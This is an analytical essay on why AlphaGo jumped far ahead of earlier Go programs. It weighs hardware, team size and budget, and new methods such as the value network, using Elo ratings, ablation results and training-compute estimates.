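The chips' rated power fell from over 40,000 watts for AlphaGo Fan to about 10,000 for AlphaGo Lee, and then to a small fraction of that for AlphaGo Zero. The first drop is weak evidence of how much computation the programs did, since AlphaGo Lee's TPUs could do more work than AlphaGo Fan's GPUs for the same power. But AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero both ran on TPUs, and AlphaGo Zero won all 100 of their games with a twelfth as many TPUs.

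Twelve times the hardware would add about 200 Elo points at the rate AlphaGo Fan gained from its cluster. AlphaGo Zero played with that disadvantage and never lost. Silver and Hassabis attribute its much greater strength and efficiency to the new algorithm.

Four TPUs were still a lot of computing power for a Go program. VentureBeat compared the four first-generation TPUs that the later program AlphaZero used with a workstation containing several Titan V graphics cards. A university group could buy such a workstation, but not AlphaGo Fan's cluster. The workstation could still do far more neural-network arithmetic than Crazy Stone's 32 CPUs.

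These results also bear on Christiano's estimate for the final version of AlphaGo, in which he deducted about three stones for computing power. At 230 points a stone, that is 690 points, or nearly seven doublings at 100 points each. A deduction that large makes sense for a program running on a huge cluster, but AlphaGo Zero ran on one machine with four TPUs, so its training would have to justify a large deduction.

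### Training compute

Computation done in advance, during training, can replace computation during play, as AlphaGo Fan's value network shows. Playing a position out many times with the strong policy network is one way to judge it accurately, but this is much too slow during a game. Silver and colleagues found that a single evaluation by the value network was nearly as accurate and took 15,000 times less computation.

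Training AlphaGo Fan took 50 GPUs about 29 days: three weeks to imitate human moves, a day to improve the policy network by playing against itself, and a week for the value network. The same training would have taken about four years on one GPU. These figures leave out the computing needed to generate the 30 million games for the value network, and a second round of self-play training that brought a small improvement.

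More training helped only if the resulting network was fast enough to use in play. DeepMind compared policy networks of three sizes in detail, with and without search. Without search, the smallest won 36% of games against the standard one and the largest won 67%. Inside AlphaGo's full search, they won 53% and 55%. The largest took two and a half times as long as the smallest to evaluate a position, so the search could examine fewer positions. Faster chips probably helped make AlphaGo Lee's larger networks practical.

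Very large amounts of training compute came only with AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero in 2017. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found in *Tracking large-scale AI models* that these two were the first AI models of any kind to use more than 10²³ FLOP (basic arithmetic operations), over ten times as much as any earlier model. The next model on a similar scale, Google's chatbot Meena, appeared in 2020. At cloud prices from December 2023, 10²³ FLOP cost hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, and it would probably have cost more in 2017, when chips did less computation per dollar.

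Training AlphaGo Fan took much less computing power than training Master or Zero. If each of its 50 GPUs averaged one to four trillion operations a second, the 29 days of training used between 1 and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Master and Zero would each have used at least 200 times as much.

The estimates for individual models can be far off. Epoch AI, the research group that maintains the database, gives each record a confidence label, and even the most reliable category allows for a threefold error. An error of that size would still leave Master and Zero well above every earlier model.

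AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero are far enough above the trend in training compute to change its slope. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (2022) analyzes the models that set new records for training compute. With Master and Zero included, the record doubled about once a year between 2015 and 2022. Without them, it doubled considerably faster, at about the same rate as from 2010 to 2015. Two very high values near the start of the period make later growth look slow. The paper cautions against relying on trends in records, since a few unusually expensive projects can dominate them.

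The ratings of the later AlphaGo versions departed from the old trend in Go at the same time as their training compute departed from the trend in AI. Master was rated 1,119 points higher than AlphaGo Lee and used a twelfth as many TPUs during games. Some of that gain came from changes in design and some from training, and DeepMind did not publish a test that separates the two. AlphaGo Zero does show that a program could be much stronger without using a large cluster during the game.

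This matters less for AlphaGo Fan. Its training used a lot of computing power by the standards of Go programmers but far less than Master's, and it was already well ahead of other programs. Giving those programs the same training compute would not have helped much, because their simple pattern models had too little capacity to benefit from it.

### The missing experiment

The most direct way to separate playing hardware from everything else would be to run an older program on AlphaGo's cluster. DeepMind's tests provide three of the four ratings needed:

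| Program | One machine | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 | not tested |
| AlphaGo Fan | 2,890 | 3,140 |

In 2016, Brundage suggested testing Crazy Stone or Zen19X on a system comparable to AlphaGo's. If Crazy Stone gained 250 points from the cluster, as AlphaGo did, hardware would account for about a fifth of the total gap, or more than two fifths if it gained 520.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo's search on 48 CPUs without either network, and its rating was only 1,457. The search was weak even with more processors than Crazy Stone had. But AlphaGo's simulations used less hand-written Go knowledge than other programs' did, so the result doesn't show how Crazy Stone would have done on the cluster.

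Research on chess programs gives an estimate of how much strength a faster computer adds. In the 1970s Ken Thompson played versions of his program Belle against one another, each searching to a different depth. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points until the program reached roughly 2,000, and less after that. David Levy and Monty Newborn estimated that searching one level deeper requires a computer six times as fast. At 200 points per level, doubling the computer's speed therefore adds about 77 points.

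For the other half, Grace used an independent rating list to compare chess programs from different years on the same hardware. Rybka 4.1 was about 200 points stronger than Rybka 1.1, the best program of 2006, and that difference must have come from the software. On the same list, doubling the number of processors appeared to add only 30 to 60 points.

Levy and Newborn also tried to confirm Thompson's result from history. Between 1978 and 1989, each extra level that faster computers made possible coincided with a 200-point rise in the best programs' ratings. Grace pointed out that if the extra levels caused the whole rise, better software contributed almost nothing, which she found implausible. It would be the same mistake to assume that AlphaGo's rating was higher only because it had more hardware.

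Part of the Go experiment is still possible because Pachi's code is public. DeepMind ran Pachi on 16 CPUs, and it earned a rating of 1,298. If each doubling of CPUs added 100 points, Pachi would reach about 1,920 on 1,202 CPUs, which is roughly Crazy Stone's rating on 32 CPUs.

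## How much of the gap came from a larger team and budget

After the deduction for hardware, AlphaGo Fan was still 690 to 960 points stronger than Crazy Stone. More people worked on AlphaGo than on any earlier Go program, which probably explains part of the remaining gap. The size of that part depends on how much work other programmers had already put into Go, which nobody measured. Plausible guesses about that work imply that the larger team explains anywhere from a small fraction of the remaining gap to all of it.

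### Who wrote the programs

Most Go programs before 2013 were the work of one or two people or a university group. Grace names nine by individuals or pairs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Pachi, and five by universities, including MoGo. Even Facebook, a large company, had only one or two people on darkforest, according to Brundage.

Figures for the size of AlphaGo's team range from 12 to 20, depending on who counts as a member. Silver said 15 in a DeepMind video. The paper by Silver and colleagues has 20 authors, including Demis Hassabis, who ran DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who worked at Google Brain, a separate research group. Hurley (2025) interviewed Silver and his colleague Ioannis Antonoglou for *Where does AlphaGo go now?* and reported that the core team had about 12 people at its largest. That team included researchers, engineers, Go players and specialists in running neural networks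 efficiently.

According to Google, two people, Silver and Aja Huang, started the project in 2013. Both already had experience with Go, since Silver had co-written a 2007 paper that improved tree search and Huang had written a Go program called Erica. Chris Maddison, a student at the University of Toronto, joined in 2014 and became the third author of the *Nature* paper (Haikara, 2016, *Google DeepMind's AlphaGo*).

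Maddison had come to Google Brain as a summer intern after Sutskever persuaded him to work on Go. TrustMeBro's *How an intern helped build the AI that shook the world* (2026), a summary of an interview Maddison gave to *New Scientist*, describes the argument. If an expert can pick the best move in half a second, the brain has time for only about one pass through its visual system. Networks in the ImageNet competition could already imitate such a pass, so a network should be able to learn to choose good moves.

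Silver told Hurley that the team spent about two years on AlphaGo before the Lee Sedol match, which puts the start of the main work in early 2014. In a lecture recorded by the University of Oxford (2016), Hassabis said that AlphaGo was beating Crazy Stone and Zen more than 99% of the time in April 2015. A 99% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 800 points. By that measure, about two thirds of the 1,211-point gap existed after little more than a year of work.

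None of these accounts gives a budget, but the team sizes allow a rough estimate of staff costs. The Fan Hui match took place about a year and a half after the main work began. Over that time, 12 people would have worked 18 person-years, and 20 people would have worked 30. Both figures are probably too high, because the team grew over time and some of the authors had other jobs. At an assumed $300,000 per person per year, the staff would have cost $5 million to $9 million. Computing and the $1 million prize for the Lee match would be additional.

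DeepMind had reasons to spend this much that were unrelated to the market for Go programs. Silver and Hassabis called games a testing ground for flexible algorithms. In the University of Oxford lecture, Hassabis said that Go attracted DeepMind because it combines intuitive pattern recognition with planning. He also said he hoped to use parts of AlphaGo in health care, robotics and digital assistants. Sales of earlier Go programs were therefore a poor guide to what a company might spend on a new one.

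### The argument from neglect

Christiano and Brundage both think that the size of the project makes AlphaGo's jump less surprising. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People had put little effort into Go programs before DeepMind started.
2. More effort makes a program stronger.
3. DeepMind put far more effort into AlphaGo than anyone had put into an earlier program.
4. People should therefore have expected a jump when DeepMind tried.

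In a conversation he and colleagues published, Christiano said DeepMind could make so much progress because there had been "extremely little investment in playing better go". He also said the AlphaGo prototype took much more engineering than any previous attempt, so its wins over the older programs were not surprising.

Brundage drew the more modest conclusion that the size of the team should slightly lower people's opinion of the achievement, since a large group of experts usually makes progress on a problem. He would have been more impressed if DeepMind had got the same result in Go with DQN, its existing program for Atari games, without redesigning it. Instead, people who knew computer Go well had developed the networks and the training for this one game.

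Some people did expect a large project to make a difference. Brundage reported that Alex Champandard, who works on AI for games, had been at a gathering about a year before the announcement where experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or another company could speed up progress in Go. In early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a form of two-player poker, how long it would take to build a superhuman Go program. Bowling said five years at most.

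Earlier, in 2007, Feng-hsiung Hsu, the lead developer of Deep Blue, had also written that a Go machine of world-champion strength could be built within ten years. He was right about the date, but he expected the machine to rely on brute-force search, as Deep Blue had.

Many other experts had expected to wait about another decade. They may have assumed that only small teams would keep working on Go programs. If so, their forecasts don't contradict the experts at Champandard's gathering.

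Those experts agreed that a big project could speed up Go, but Brundage's brief report doesn't include a figure for how much, so a gain of one stone would have fitted their prediction as well as a gain of five. To explain the size of AlphaGo's jump by its larger team and budget, we would need to know how much effort had gone into Go before and how much strength each additional year of work produces.

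### How neglected Go was

Nobody has a good figure for the effort that went into earlier Go programs. Grace collected data mostly on results because the work behind them is harder to measure. She pointed out that even if one person wrote a program, it is unclear how much of their time they spent on it and how many of the ideas came from other people.

Some evidence suggests that Go was not badly neglected. The Ing Cup offered increasingly large prizes in the 1990s, and university groups had worked on Go for many years. In a discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues on the Go programmers' mailing list, Simon Lucas, a researcher in game AI, described Go as "reasonably mature and strongly contested". He could not think of another such challenge in which a new system had made so large an improvement. Hassabis also said that many smart people had been working on the problem for over a decade.

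The premise is more convincing for individual programs than for the whole field. AlphaGo had perhaps ten times as many people as a typical rival, but Grace's list alone has 14 programs. If each had one person working half time, that would equal seven full-time people, and DeepMind's core team of 12 would have less than tripled the total effort. Programmers who work separately duplicate some work, but they also learn from each other's published ideas.

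If programs were gaining 230 points a year and half of this came from better software, as Grace estimated, then all the programmers together added 115 points a year. Dividing 115 by the number of full-time programmers gives the gain per person-year, and multiplying that by AlphaGo's 18 to 30 person-years gives a rough estimate of the gain to expect from DeepMind's team.

| Assumed time spent on each of the 14 programs | Full-time equivalents | Points per person-year | Expected gain for AlphaGo Fan |
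|---|---|---|---|
| One person, one day a week | 2.8 | 41 | 740 to 1,230 |
| One person, half time | 7 | 16 | 300 to 490 |
| One person, full time | 14 | 8 | 150 to 250 |

If the earlier programmers worked only one day a week, DeepMind's extra effort could explain most or all of the remaining 690 to 960 points. If they worked full time, it would explain about 15% to 36%. The university groups probably had more than one person each, which would further lower the gains expected from DeepMind's extra effort.

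The expected gains in the table also depend on the past rate of progress. From 2012 to January 2016, programs gained about 0.3 stones a year on KGS rather than one stone. At that rate, every expected gain falls by 70%, and even the most generous case explains little more than half of the remaining gap. This may be the better rate to use, since AlphaGo's developers were also working during those years. But using it assumes that they would have had no better ideas about where to put their effort than the people whose programs had stalled.

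### What a larger team could do

The table is also based on the assumption that twice as much work produces twice as much progress. Nobody has tested this by giving teams of different sizes the same method and comparing the resulting programs.

Some evidence suggests that a larger team let DeepMind try more ideas and improve several parts of the program at once. According to Hurley, team members proposed changes at a whiteboard, such as networks that reflected the symmetries of the Go board, then tested them and recorded the scores on an internal leaderboard. Versions of AlphaGo also played one another around the clock.

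The Go programmer Magnus Persson wrote on the mailing list that the engineering impressed him most, because DeepMind had combined several components that would each have made a strong program alone. He thought programmers often got stuck perfecting one part when they needed to add another. He also said he lacked the time and resources to train neural networks for his own program.

Petr Baudis, one of Pachi's programmers, said that generating the games and training the value network took so much computation that an individual would have struggled to do even a tenth of it. But he added that it is hard to turn more hardware into a stronger program, as anyone who had run tree search on a cluster knew. A large budget therefore helped only because DeepMind also had people who could make use of the machines.

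Another contributor recalled that Detlef Schmicker, who was also writing a Go program, tried in February 2015 to train a network to predict the winner, as AlphaGo's value network does. One programmer could have the same basic idea as DeepMind, but making it work took a lot of data and computing power. This is some of the best evidence that resources mattered, although it doesn't show whether Schmicker would have succeeded with DeepMind's budget.

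AlphaGo's components were familiar, which also favours an explanation based on effort. Dean (2026), in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later*, writes that DeepMind built the program from fairly standard pieces that most of her students at Cornell already know. What students know in 2026 is weak evidence of what was standard in 2014, since AlphaGo helped make some of these techniques famous. Baudis provides better evidence. In January 2016, he was slightly disappointed that DeepMind had not needed to invent any really new machine-learning models.

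Chess offers a reason to be cautious about using team size to explain a program's strength. In 2013 the top-rated chess program was Houdini, which Robert Houdart had developed alone. He told an interviewer that he had relied on techniques from two programs with public code, Stockfish and IPPOLIT, and that twenty years earlier he would have had to invent every part himself. A single programmer who can build on other people's work may therefore do better than a team that starts from nothing. AlphaGo's team could also use published work, which makes it harder to say how much of the program's strength came from the team itself.

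It is also unclear how much a larger team could have achieved with the older methods, which had stalled at a four-stone handicap against professionals. A dozen more people might have got past that level, but there is little reason to think they would have gained several stones by refining the same kind of program.

Effort and method are also hard to separate because the new method may have caused some of the extra spending. Maddison agreed to work on Go because Sutskever had convinced him that neural networks could now learn to choose good moves. If DeepMind enlarged the team for the same reason, attributing all the progress that followed to the larger team would give the method too little credit.

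### Whether a jump in spending counts

Even if the larger team explained all of the remaining gap, AlphaGo could still be a discontinuity, depending on what the old trend was meant to predict.

One argument that AlphaGo was not a discontinuity is that the earlier trend came from small teams. Grace assumed that the number of people working on a problem stays roughly stable over a few years, so a sudden jump in results probably has some other cause. That assumption failed when DeepMind put a dozen specialists to work on Go with Google's computers. The yearly results of a few individuals and university groups don't indicate what a team like that could achieve, so AlphaGo's success would not mean that the earlier record was misleading.

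However, nobody had forecast the spending either. In 2014, someone trying to predict when a program would beat a professional could look up Zen's rating, but DeepMind's plans were not public. Accounting for the project's cost afterwards helps explain the jump but doesn't make it any easier to predict.

AI Impacts would also count such a jump, whatever its cause. Several discontinuities in its study came from a sudden increase in investment. The *Great Eastern*, for example, was far ahead of the trend in ship size because its owners paid for a ship much larger than any other. Excluding all such jumps would remove some of the clearest cases.

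Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about a more extreme case, the atomic bomb. Yudkowsky said that plotting destruction against the whole arms industry's spending, instead of plotting destruction per bomb, could make even the bomb look like ordinary progress. Christiano replied that the Manhattan Project, which developed the bomb, took years and tens of billions of dollars. He thought it was no coincidence that the country that built the bomb was spending so heavily on weapons. But by his own estimate, the project was only a couple of percent of total munitions spending.

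Yudkowsky's example shows that adjusting for spending can hide changes that matter. Destruction per dollar may be the right measure for studying the efficiency of the arms industry, but a city's defenders would care about the power of each bomb. Similarly, people who wanted to know when professionals would start losing to programs needed to forecast the programs' actual strength. For them, AlphaGo was early regardless of its funding. But researchers who want to know whether methods improve suddenly should first subtract the effect of the extra effort.

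The cause of the gap also affects what AlphaGo suggests about other technologies. Christiano expects large jumps to become rarer as a technology grows more important, because more people work on it and a single project adds a smaller share of the total effort. A dozen people were enough to increase the total effort in Go significantly, but they would add only about 0.1% to a field with 10,000 researchers.

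Yudkowsky doubted that investors and companies would be so sensible. In the conversation that Christiano and colleagues published, he said he had read about the difficulties of Evergrande, a Chinese property company, weeks before they caused sharp falls in financial markets. He argued that if traders with money at stake react late to public news, companies may also fail to invest early in an important technology. This is a fair objection to assuming that important fields always attract enough effort, but it doesn't show that one company could transform them as easily as DeepMind transformed Go.

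### A trend adjusted for effort

A forecast that took effort into account could use a formula such as

yearly gain = *g* × (*E* / *E*₀)^*b*

Here *g* is the usual gain from better software, *E*₀ is the usual amount of work in a year, and *E* is the amount in the year being forecast. The exponent *b* describes the returns to extra work. Four times the usual work produces four times the usual gain if *b* is 1, but only twice the gain if *b* is ½.

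Only *g* has a reasonable estimate for Go. Estimating *E*₀ would require records of the hours people spent on each program, including failed experiments. It would also require deciding how to count borrowed ideas, and whether an hour of Silver's time equals an hour of a beginner's. The programs' ratings would have to come from tests on the same hardware with the same time limits.

Estimating *b* would be harder, because it requires cases where the amount of work changed and the method did not. DeepMind may have some of this data, because its internal leaderboard recorded the scores of successive versions of AlphaGo while the team grew from two people to about 12. Combined with the dates when people joined and a list of the changes they made, those scores could show whether progress sped up as the team grew.

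## How much of the gap came from new methods

New methods are the most likely explanation for the 690 to 960 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan's lead that hardware does not explain. Many of these methods were already public when AlphaGo beat Fan Hui in October 2015. Two research groups had shown in December 2014 that a deep neural network could choose good moves, and Facebook's researchers were about to add such a network to a tree search. AlphaGo's largest addition was the value network, which added about 470 points in DeepMind's tests, roughly half of the single-machine version's lead over Crazy Stone.

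### Networks that predict moves

Programs that predict expert moves existed before AlphaGo, but until 2014 they played badly. The best predicted about 41% of strong amateurs' moves. Researchers reported that such programs lost to GnuGo, a 5 kyu program, when they played without search.

Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, got much better play from an eight-layer network trained for four days on one graphics chip. It predicted 44.4% of the moves in games from KGS. Playing the move it rated most likely, with no search, it beat GnuGo in 86% of games and Fuego, an open-source tree-search program, in 12%. They estimated its rank at 4 to 5 kyu. Clark and Storkey expected further gains from scaling up, because larger networks had almost always predicted moves more accurately. They called adding such a network to a full Go program the most obvious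 next step, and thought the result could surpass the existing programs.

In the same month, Maddison, Huang and two colleagues, all of whom later worked on AlphaGo, published results from a larger network in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2014). They trained networks of several sizes on KGS games and played each one against GnuGo, again without search. In the table, a filter is a small pattern detector that a layer applies across the whole board, and the last column uses the Elo formula to convert the win rate into a rating difference.

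| Network | Moves predicted | Wins against GnuGo | Elo lead over GnuGo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, 16 filters | 37.5% | 3.4% | −581 |
| 3 layers, 128 filters | 48.0% | 61.8% | 84 |
| 6 layers, 128 filters | 51.2% | 84.4% | 293 |
| 10 layers, 128 filters | 54.5% | 94.7% | 501 |
| 12 layers, 128 filters | 55.2% | 97.2% | 616 |

The largest network predicted moves about as well as Aja Huang, a 6 dan amateur, who got 52% right on a sample of the same positions. From the second row to the last, accuracy rose by 7.2 percentage points and the lead over GnuGo grew by 532 Elo points, or about 74 Elo points per percentage point.

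The 12-layer network was much weaker than the best programs. It won 47% of games against Pachi when Pachi ran 10,000 simulations a move, but only 11% when Pachi ran 100,000. Maddison and colleagues then added a tree search to the network. With 100,000 simulations a move, the combined program beat the network alone in 87% of games, a lead of about 330 Elo points. DeepMind had therefore published a working program with two of AlphaGo's main parts, a policy network and a tree search, ten months before the match with Fan Hui.

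### Darkforest and Zen19X

Facebook's darkforest improved on these networks within a year. In *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction*, Tian and Zhu (2015) trained some of their networks to predict the next three moves instead of one, hoping to make them follow a plan. Accuracy on the next move was 57.1%, only about two percentage points above DeepMind's result from 2014. But the strongest version, darkfores2, won 73% of its games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations a move, compared with 11% for DeepMind's network. By the Elo formula, that is a gain of about 530 points.

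Much of this gain seems to have come from the network's larger size. When Tian and Zhu cut their network to about as many parameters as DeepMind's, it won 43% of games against Pachi at 10,000 simulations, slightly less than DeepMind's had. Predicting three moves instead of one added 10 to 15 percentage points to the win rate. Tian and Zhu also trained the stronger versions on professional games, which contain fewer mistakes than the amateur games on KGS.

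On KGS, the first darkforest network held a rank of 1 kyu to 1 dan without search, and darkfores2 held 3 dan. If Clark and Storkey's estimate of 4 to 5 kyu for their network was about right, networks playing without search had gained six or seven grades in little more than a year, far faster than the old trend of one stone a year. These gains did not raise the record for the strongest program, because the networks had started so far below Zen and Crazy Stone.

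Adding a tree search took Facebook's program to 5 dan. This version, darkfmcts3, ran 75,000 simulations a move on 44 GPUs. It beat Zen once and split two games with a Korean 6 dan professional who gave it a four-stone handicap. A version with 64 GPUs came third in the KGS computer tournament of January 2016, behind Zen and DolBaram. Tian and Zhu write that it would have come first if a time management fault had not made it lose a game it was winning against Zen.

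In the same month, Zen19X, an experimental version of Zen that used neural networks, briefly held a rank in the 7 dan range. That is one grade, or about 230 points, above Crazy Stone's 6 dan, and would reduce AlphaGo's lead on a single machine from 961 points to about 730. The published programs were already improving again when DeepMind announced its result, though Zen19X reached 7 dan three months after AlphaGo beat Fan Hui.

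### What AlphaGo added

The policy network AlphaGo used against Fan Hui was no better at predicting moves than the networks already described. It predicted 55.4% of moves, almost exactly as many as DeepMind's 2014 network. Silver and colleagues also reported an accuracy of 57.0%, but for a larger network whose answers they averaged over all eight rotations and reflections of the board. The averaging made that network so slow that AlphaGo won only 5% of games with it against the version that used the match network.

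Without search, AlphaGo's policy network played at about the same level as Facebook's, darkfores2. Its rating was 1,517, which is 219 points above Pachi, a 2 dan program. That suggests a rank of about 3 dan, the same as darkfores2.

DeepMind's second policy network, which had improved by playing against earlier versions of itself, was stronger. It won 85% of games against Pachi at 100,000 simulations a move, and Silver and colleagues compare this with the 11% of 2014. The difference is about 660 Elo points. However, darkfores2 had covered about 530 of those points by imitating human games, without any self-play. (Facebook tested against a newer version of Pachi, so the comparison is approximate.)

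AlphaGo's advantage over darkforest therefore came from the rest of the program. Its most important new part was a value network that worked on the full 19 by 19 board. Researchers had tried to train programs to evaluate positions through self-play since the 1990s, but NeuroGo, one of the better attempts, reached only about 13 kyu on that board size. AlphaGo's value network predicted the results of expert games more accurately than the average of 100 fast rollouts.

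The two programs also used their policy networks differently. Darkforest's search considered only the network's top three to five moves and ignored the probabilities the network gave them. Tian and Zhu list this cutoff as a weakness, since it may exclude the one move that saves a group of stones. AlphaGo kept every legal move and used the probabilities to decide which to try first. DeepMind's researchers also left out several search techniques that most earlier Go programs relied on, because these seemed to add nothing once AlphaGo had a policy network.

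### AlphaGo with parts removed

Silver and colleagues measured what each part of AlphaGo contributed by removing one or more parts and rating the resulting programs, a test called an ablation. Each version ran on a single machine with 48 CPUs and up to eight GPUs, and had five seconds per move. In versions with a search but no policy network, a simpler pattern model proposed the moves.

| Parts in use | Elo rating | Compared with Crazy Stone |
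|---|---|---|
| Policy network, value network, rollouts | 2,890 | +961 |
| Policy network, rollouts | 2,416 | +487 |
| Policy network, value network | 2,177 | +248 |
| Value network, rollouts | 2,077 | +148 |
| Value network | 1,655 | −274 |
| Policy network, no search | 1,517 | −412 |
| Rollouts | 1,457 | −472 |

Even with any one of its three parts removed, AlphaGo was stronger than Crazy Stone, so no single part explains the whole lead. The version without the value network is the most informative, because DeepMind had already published the combination of the other two parts in 2014. That version was 487 points above Crazy Stone, and adding the value network gained another 474.

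The separate gains do not sum to the combined gain, because the effect of each part depends on which others are present. The version with only rollouts is rated 1,457. Adding the policy network raises this by 959 points and adding the value network raises it by 620, which total 1,579, but adding both raises it by only 1,433. The two networks' effects overlap somewhat because the policy network keeps the search away from bad moves and the value network helps identify them sooner, so each has less to correct when the other is present.

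The policy network and the rollouts, by contrast, add more together than separately. Adding the policy network to the version with only a value network gains 522 points, and adding the rollouts gains 422, for a total of 944. Adding both gains 1,235, possibly because a search that considers fewer moves can run more rollouts for each.

The policy network therefore adds 522, 813 or 959 points, depending on which version it is added to. The order also affects how the lead is divided up. If the value network is added first, it accounts for 620 points instead of 474.

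Later improvements can make a part of a program unnecessary. AlphaGo Fan was 713 points weaker without rollouts, but two years later AlphaGo Zero was far stronger and used none, because its network evaluated positions well enough without them.

These ratings are also approximate. The policy network without search won 48% of its games against the version with a value network and rollouts, although its rating was 560 points lower. The uncertainty range is 33% to 65%, and even the low end corresponds to a gap of about 120 points.

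### The changes of 2017

DeepMind ran a cleaner test of network design for AlphaGo Zero. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same two million games, which an earlier run of AlphaGo Zero had played against itself. They then used each network in the same search, with five seconds a move.

The four networks covered every combination of two design choices. The first was whether to use plain layers, as in AlphaGo Lee, or a residual network, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input instead of replacing it. Residual networks are easier to train when very deep, and researchers in image recognition had already adopted them. The second was whether to use separate policy and value networks or one network that does both jobs.

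Residual layers raised the rating by more than 600 points, and combining the two networks added about 600 more. The combined network predicted human moves slightly less accurately but judged positions better. Silver and colleagues attribute part of its gain to faster computation and more of it to the network having to learn features useful for both tasks.

These two changes were worth about 1,200 points, more than single-machine AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone. But the figure comes from games between closely related programs, which can exaggerate gains. The residual networks also had about 40 layers instead of 12, so the test does not separate the effect of the residual design from that of the extra depth it allowed.

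AlphaGo Master, which already had the new design, was 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. That is close to 1,200, which suggests that network design explains a large part of that step. However, the test gave all four networks the same games, so it did not measure the effect of Master's new training method.

To compare learning from people with learning from self-play, Silver and colleagues also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to imitate the players in the KGS games. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught version overtook it within 24 hours of training. Silver and colleagues plot the ratings as curves and do not give a number for the network trained on human games.

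Self-play probably made the same network at least 600 points stronger than imitation did. The self-taught version passed AlphaGo Lee only after 36 hours, so the human-trained player was probably weaker than AlphaGo Lee. After 72 hours, the self-taught version beat AlphaGo Lee in all 100 games, so it was very likely at least 600 points stronger than AlphaGo Lee. This lower limit is rough, partly because the 100 games had much longer time limits than the games behind the curves.

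The final versions were much closer. AlphaGo Master started from human games and used rollouts and some hand-designed inputs. AlphaGo Zero used none of these and finished 327 points ahead. That difference also includes any effect of Zero's 40 days of training, so it doesn't measure how much human games helped or hurt.

The self-taught network played better than the human-trained one but was worse at predicting people's moves. After three days of training, it matched the human move in professional games 49% of the time, compared with 54% for the human-trained network. In 2014, prediction accuracy had been a good guide to strength because the networks were weaker than the players they imitated, but this changed once the networks became stronger than those players.

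### Small additions and large gains

The precursors support two readings of AlphaGo. The first is that it was an unusually good version of something that was coming anyway, because DeepMind combined methods that others already knew at a time when programs with neural networks were improving quickly. Clark and Storkey had named combining a neural network with tree search as the next step, and both Facebook's and Zen's programmers took it.

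Yudkowsky accepts most of these facts but draws a different conclusion. In 2021, he commented on an essay by Christiano about how gradually AI will change the world. He argued that having 19 of the 20 critical insights behind its successor doesn't give a program 95% of the successor's ability. AlphaGo's technical precursors, he wrote, "wouldn't be smooth precursors on a graph of Go-playing ability".

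He thinks the same happened with AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. In his view, it combined pieces that already existed in various parts of the field, and only DeepMind knew how to build something so complicated from them. If so, the skill of combining known parts can be scarce, and we can't tell who has it from a list of the parts.

His claim that AlphaGo contained little innovation is hard to test, because it depends on what counts as a part. He counts techniques as basic as matrix multiplication. By that standard, almost every program is nearly all old technology, and the share that is new is a poor guide to how surprising its results should be.

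The ablations are a better test, and they partly support him. If AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone were proportional to how many of its three main parts it used, removing one would leave about two thirds of the lead. Removing the value network left 51%, removing the rollouts left 26%, and removing the policy network left 15%, so each part added more than a third of the lead when combined with the other two.

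Darkforest is another example. It combined tree search and rollouts with a policy network about as strong as AlphaGo's, so it had the same parts as the AlphaGo version rated 2,416. At 230 points a stone, that AlphaGo version was about two stones above Crazy Stone, or 8 dan. The Darkforest version darkfmcts3 was 5 dan, with more than five times as many GPUs. KGS ranks and DeepMind's ratings don't convert exactly, and AlphaGo had many more CPUs for its rollouts, but a gap of about three grades suggests that how the parts were combined mattered a great deal.

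But the same tests also suggest that the jump didn't have to come all at once. The version without the value network was almost exactly halfway in strength between Crazy Stone and the full single-machine program. If DeepMind had entered it in a public tournament in early 2015, people would have seen two jumps of about two stones each. AlphaGo was already beating Crazy Stone and Zen in 99% of games that April, so a version of roughly this strength probably existed by then. Strength rose more smoothly across the unpublished programs than the jump from published techniques suggests.

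In the later conversation with Cotra, Christiano replied by asking whether Yudkowsky expected neural networks that evaluate positions to cause a noticeable jump in the graph of chess programs' strength. Many more people had worked on chess programs, so if the same technique caused a jump in Go but not in chess, the jump would be due mainly to the state of the field rather than the technique. The ratings that AI Impacts studied do not settle this, because they end in 2018, only a year after DeepMind first applied AlphaGo Zero's method to chess.

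The Go evidence favours Yudkowsky on how techniques relate to results. Darkforest gained about 530 Elo points alongside a rise of two percentage points in prediction accuracy, and AlphaGo Zero gained more than 600 with a network design borrowed from image recognition. Someone who followed only the research papers could have known nearly every technique in AlphaGo and still badly underestimated its strength. The evidence that such gains must be sudden is weaker, since most of them came in steps that DeepMind could measure separately.

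### The share left for method

The answer depends on which program stands for the old methods. The table converts points to years at 200 to 230 points a year.

| What counts as new method | Elo points | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| All of AlphaGo Fan's lead over Crazy Stone except hardware | 690 to 960 | 3.0 to 4.8 |
| Its single-machine lead over Zen19X, at 7 dan | about 730 | 3.2 to 3.7 |
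| The value network alone | 474 | 2.1 to 2.4 |

The first row is the best estimate for AlphaGo's methods as a whole, at between 57% and 79% of the full 1,211-point gap. The last row is closer to what was new in October 2015, since DeepMind had already published the rest of the basic design. That row leaves out the improvements that made AlphaGo's search so much better than darkforest's.

All of these figures already include the gains from the larger team's work on developing and tuning the methods, so subtracting a separate amount for effort would count the same points twice.

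The GPUs are a larger source of uncertainty, because the estimate counts the eight GPUs in the single-machine version of AlphaGo as part of the method. If Crazy Stone could also have used them, and each had done the work of 100 CPUs, it would have gained about 470 points, and only about 490 of the 961 would be due to the method. This allowance for hardware is generous, but it means the method's share could be as low as two fifths of the full gap. Errors in the ratings add another 100 or 200 points of uncertainty.

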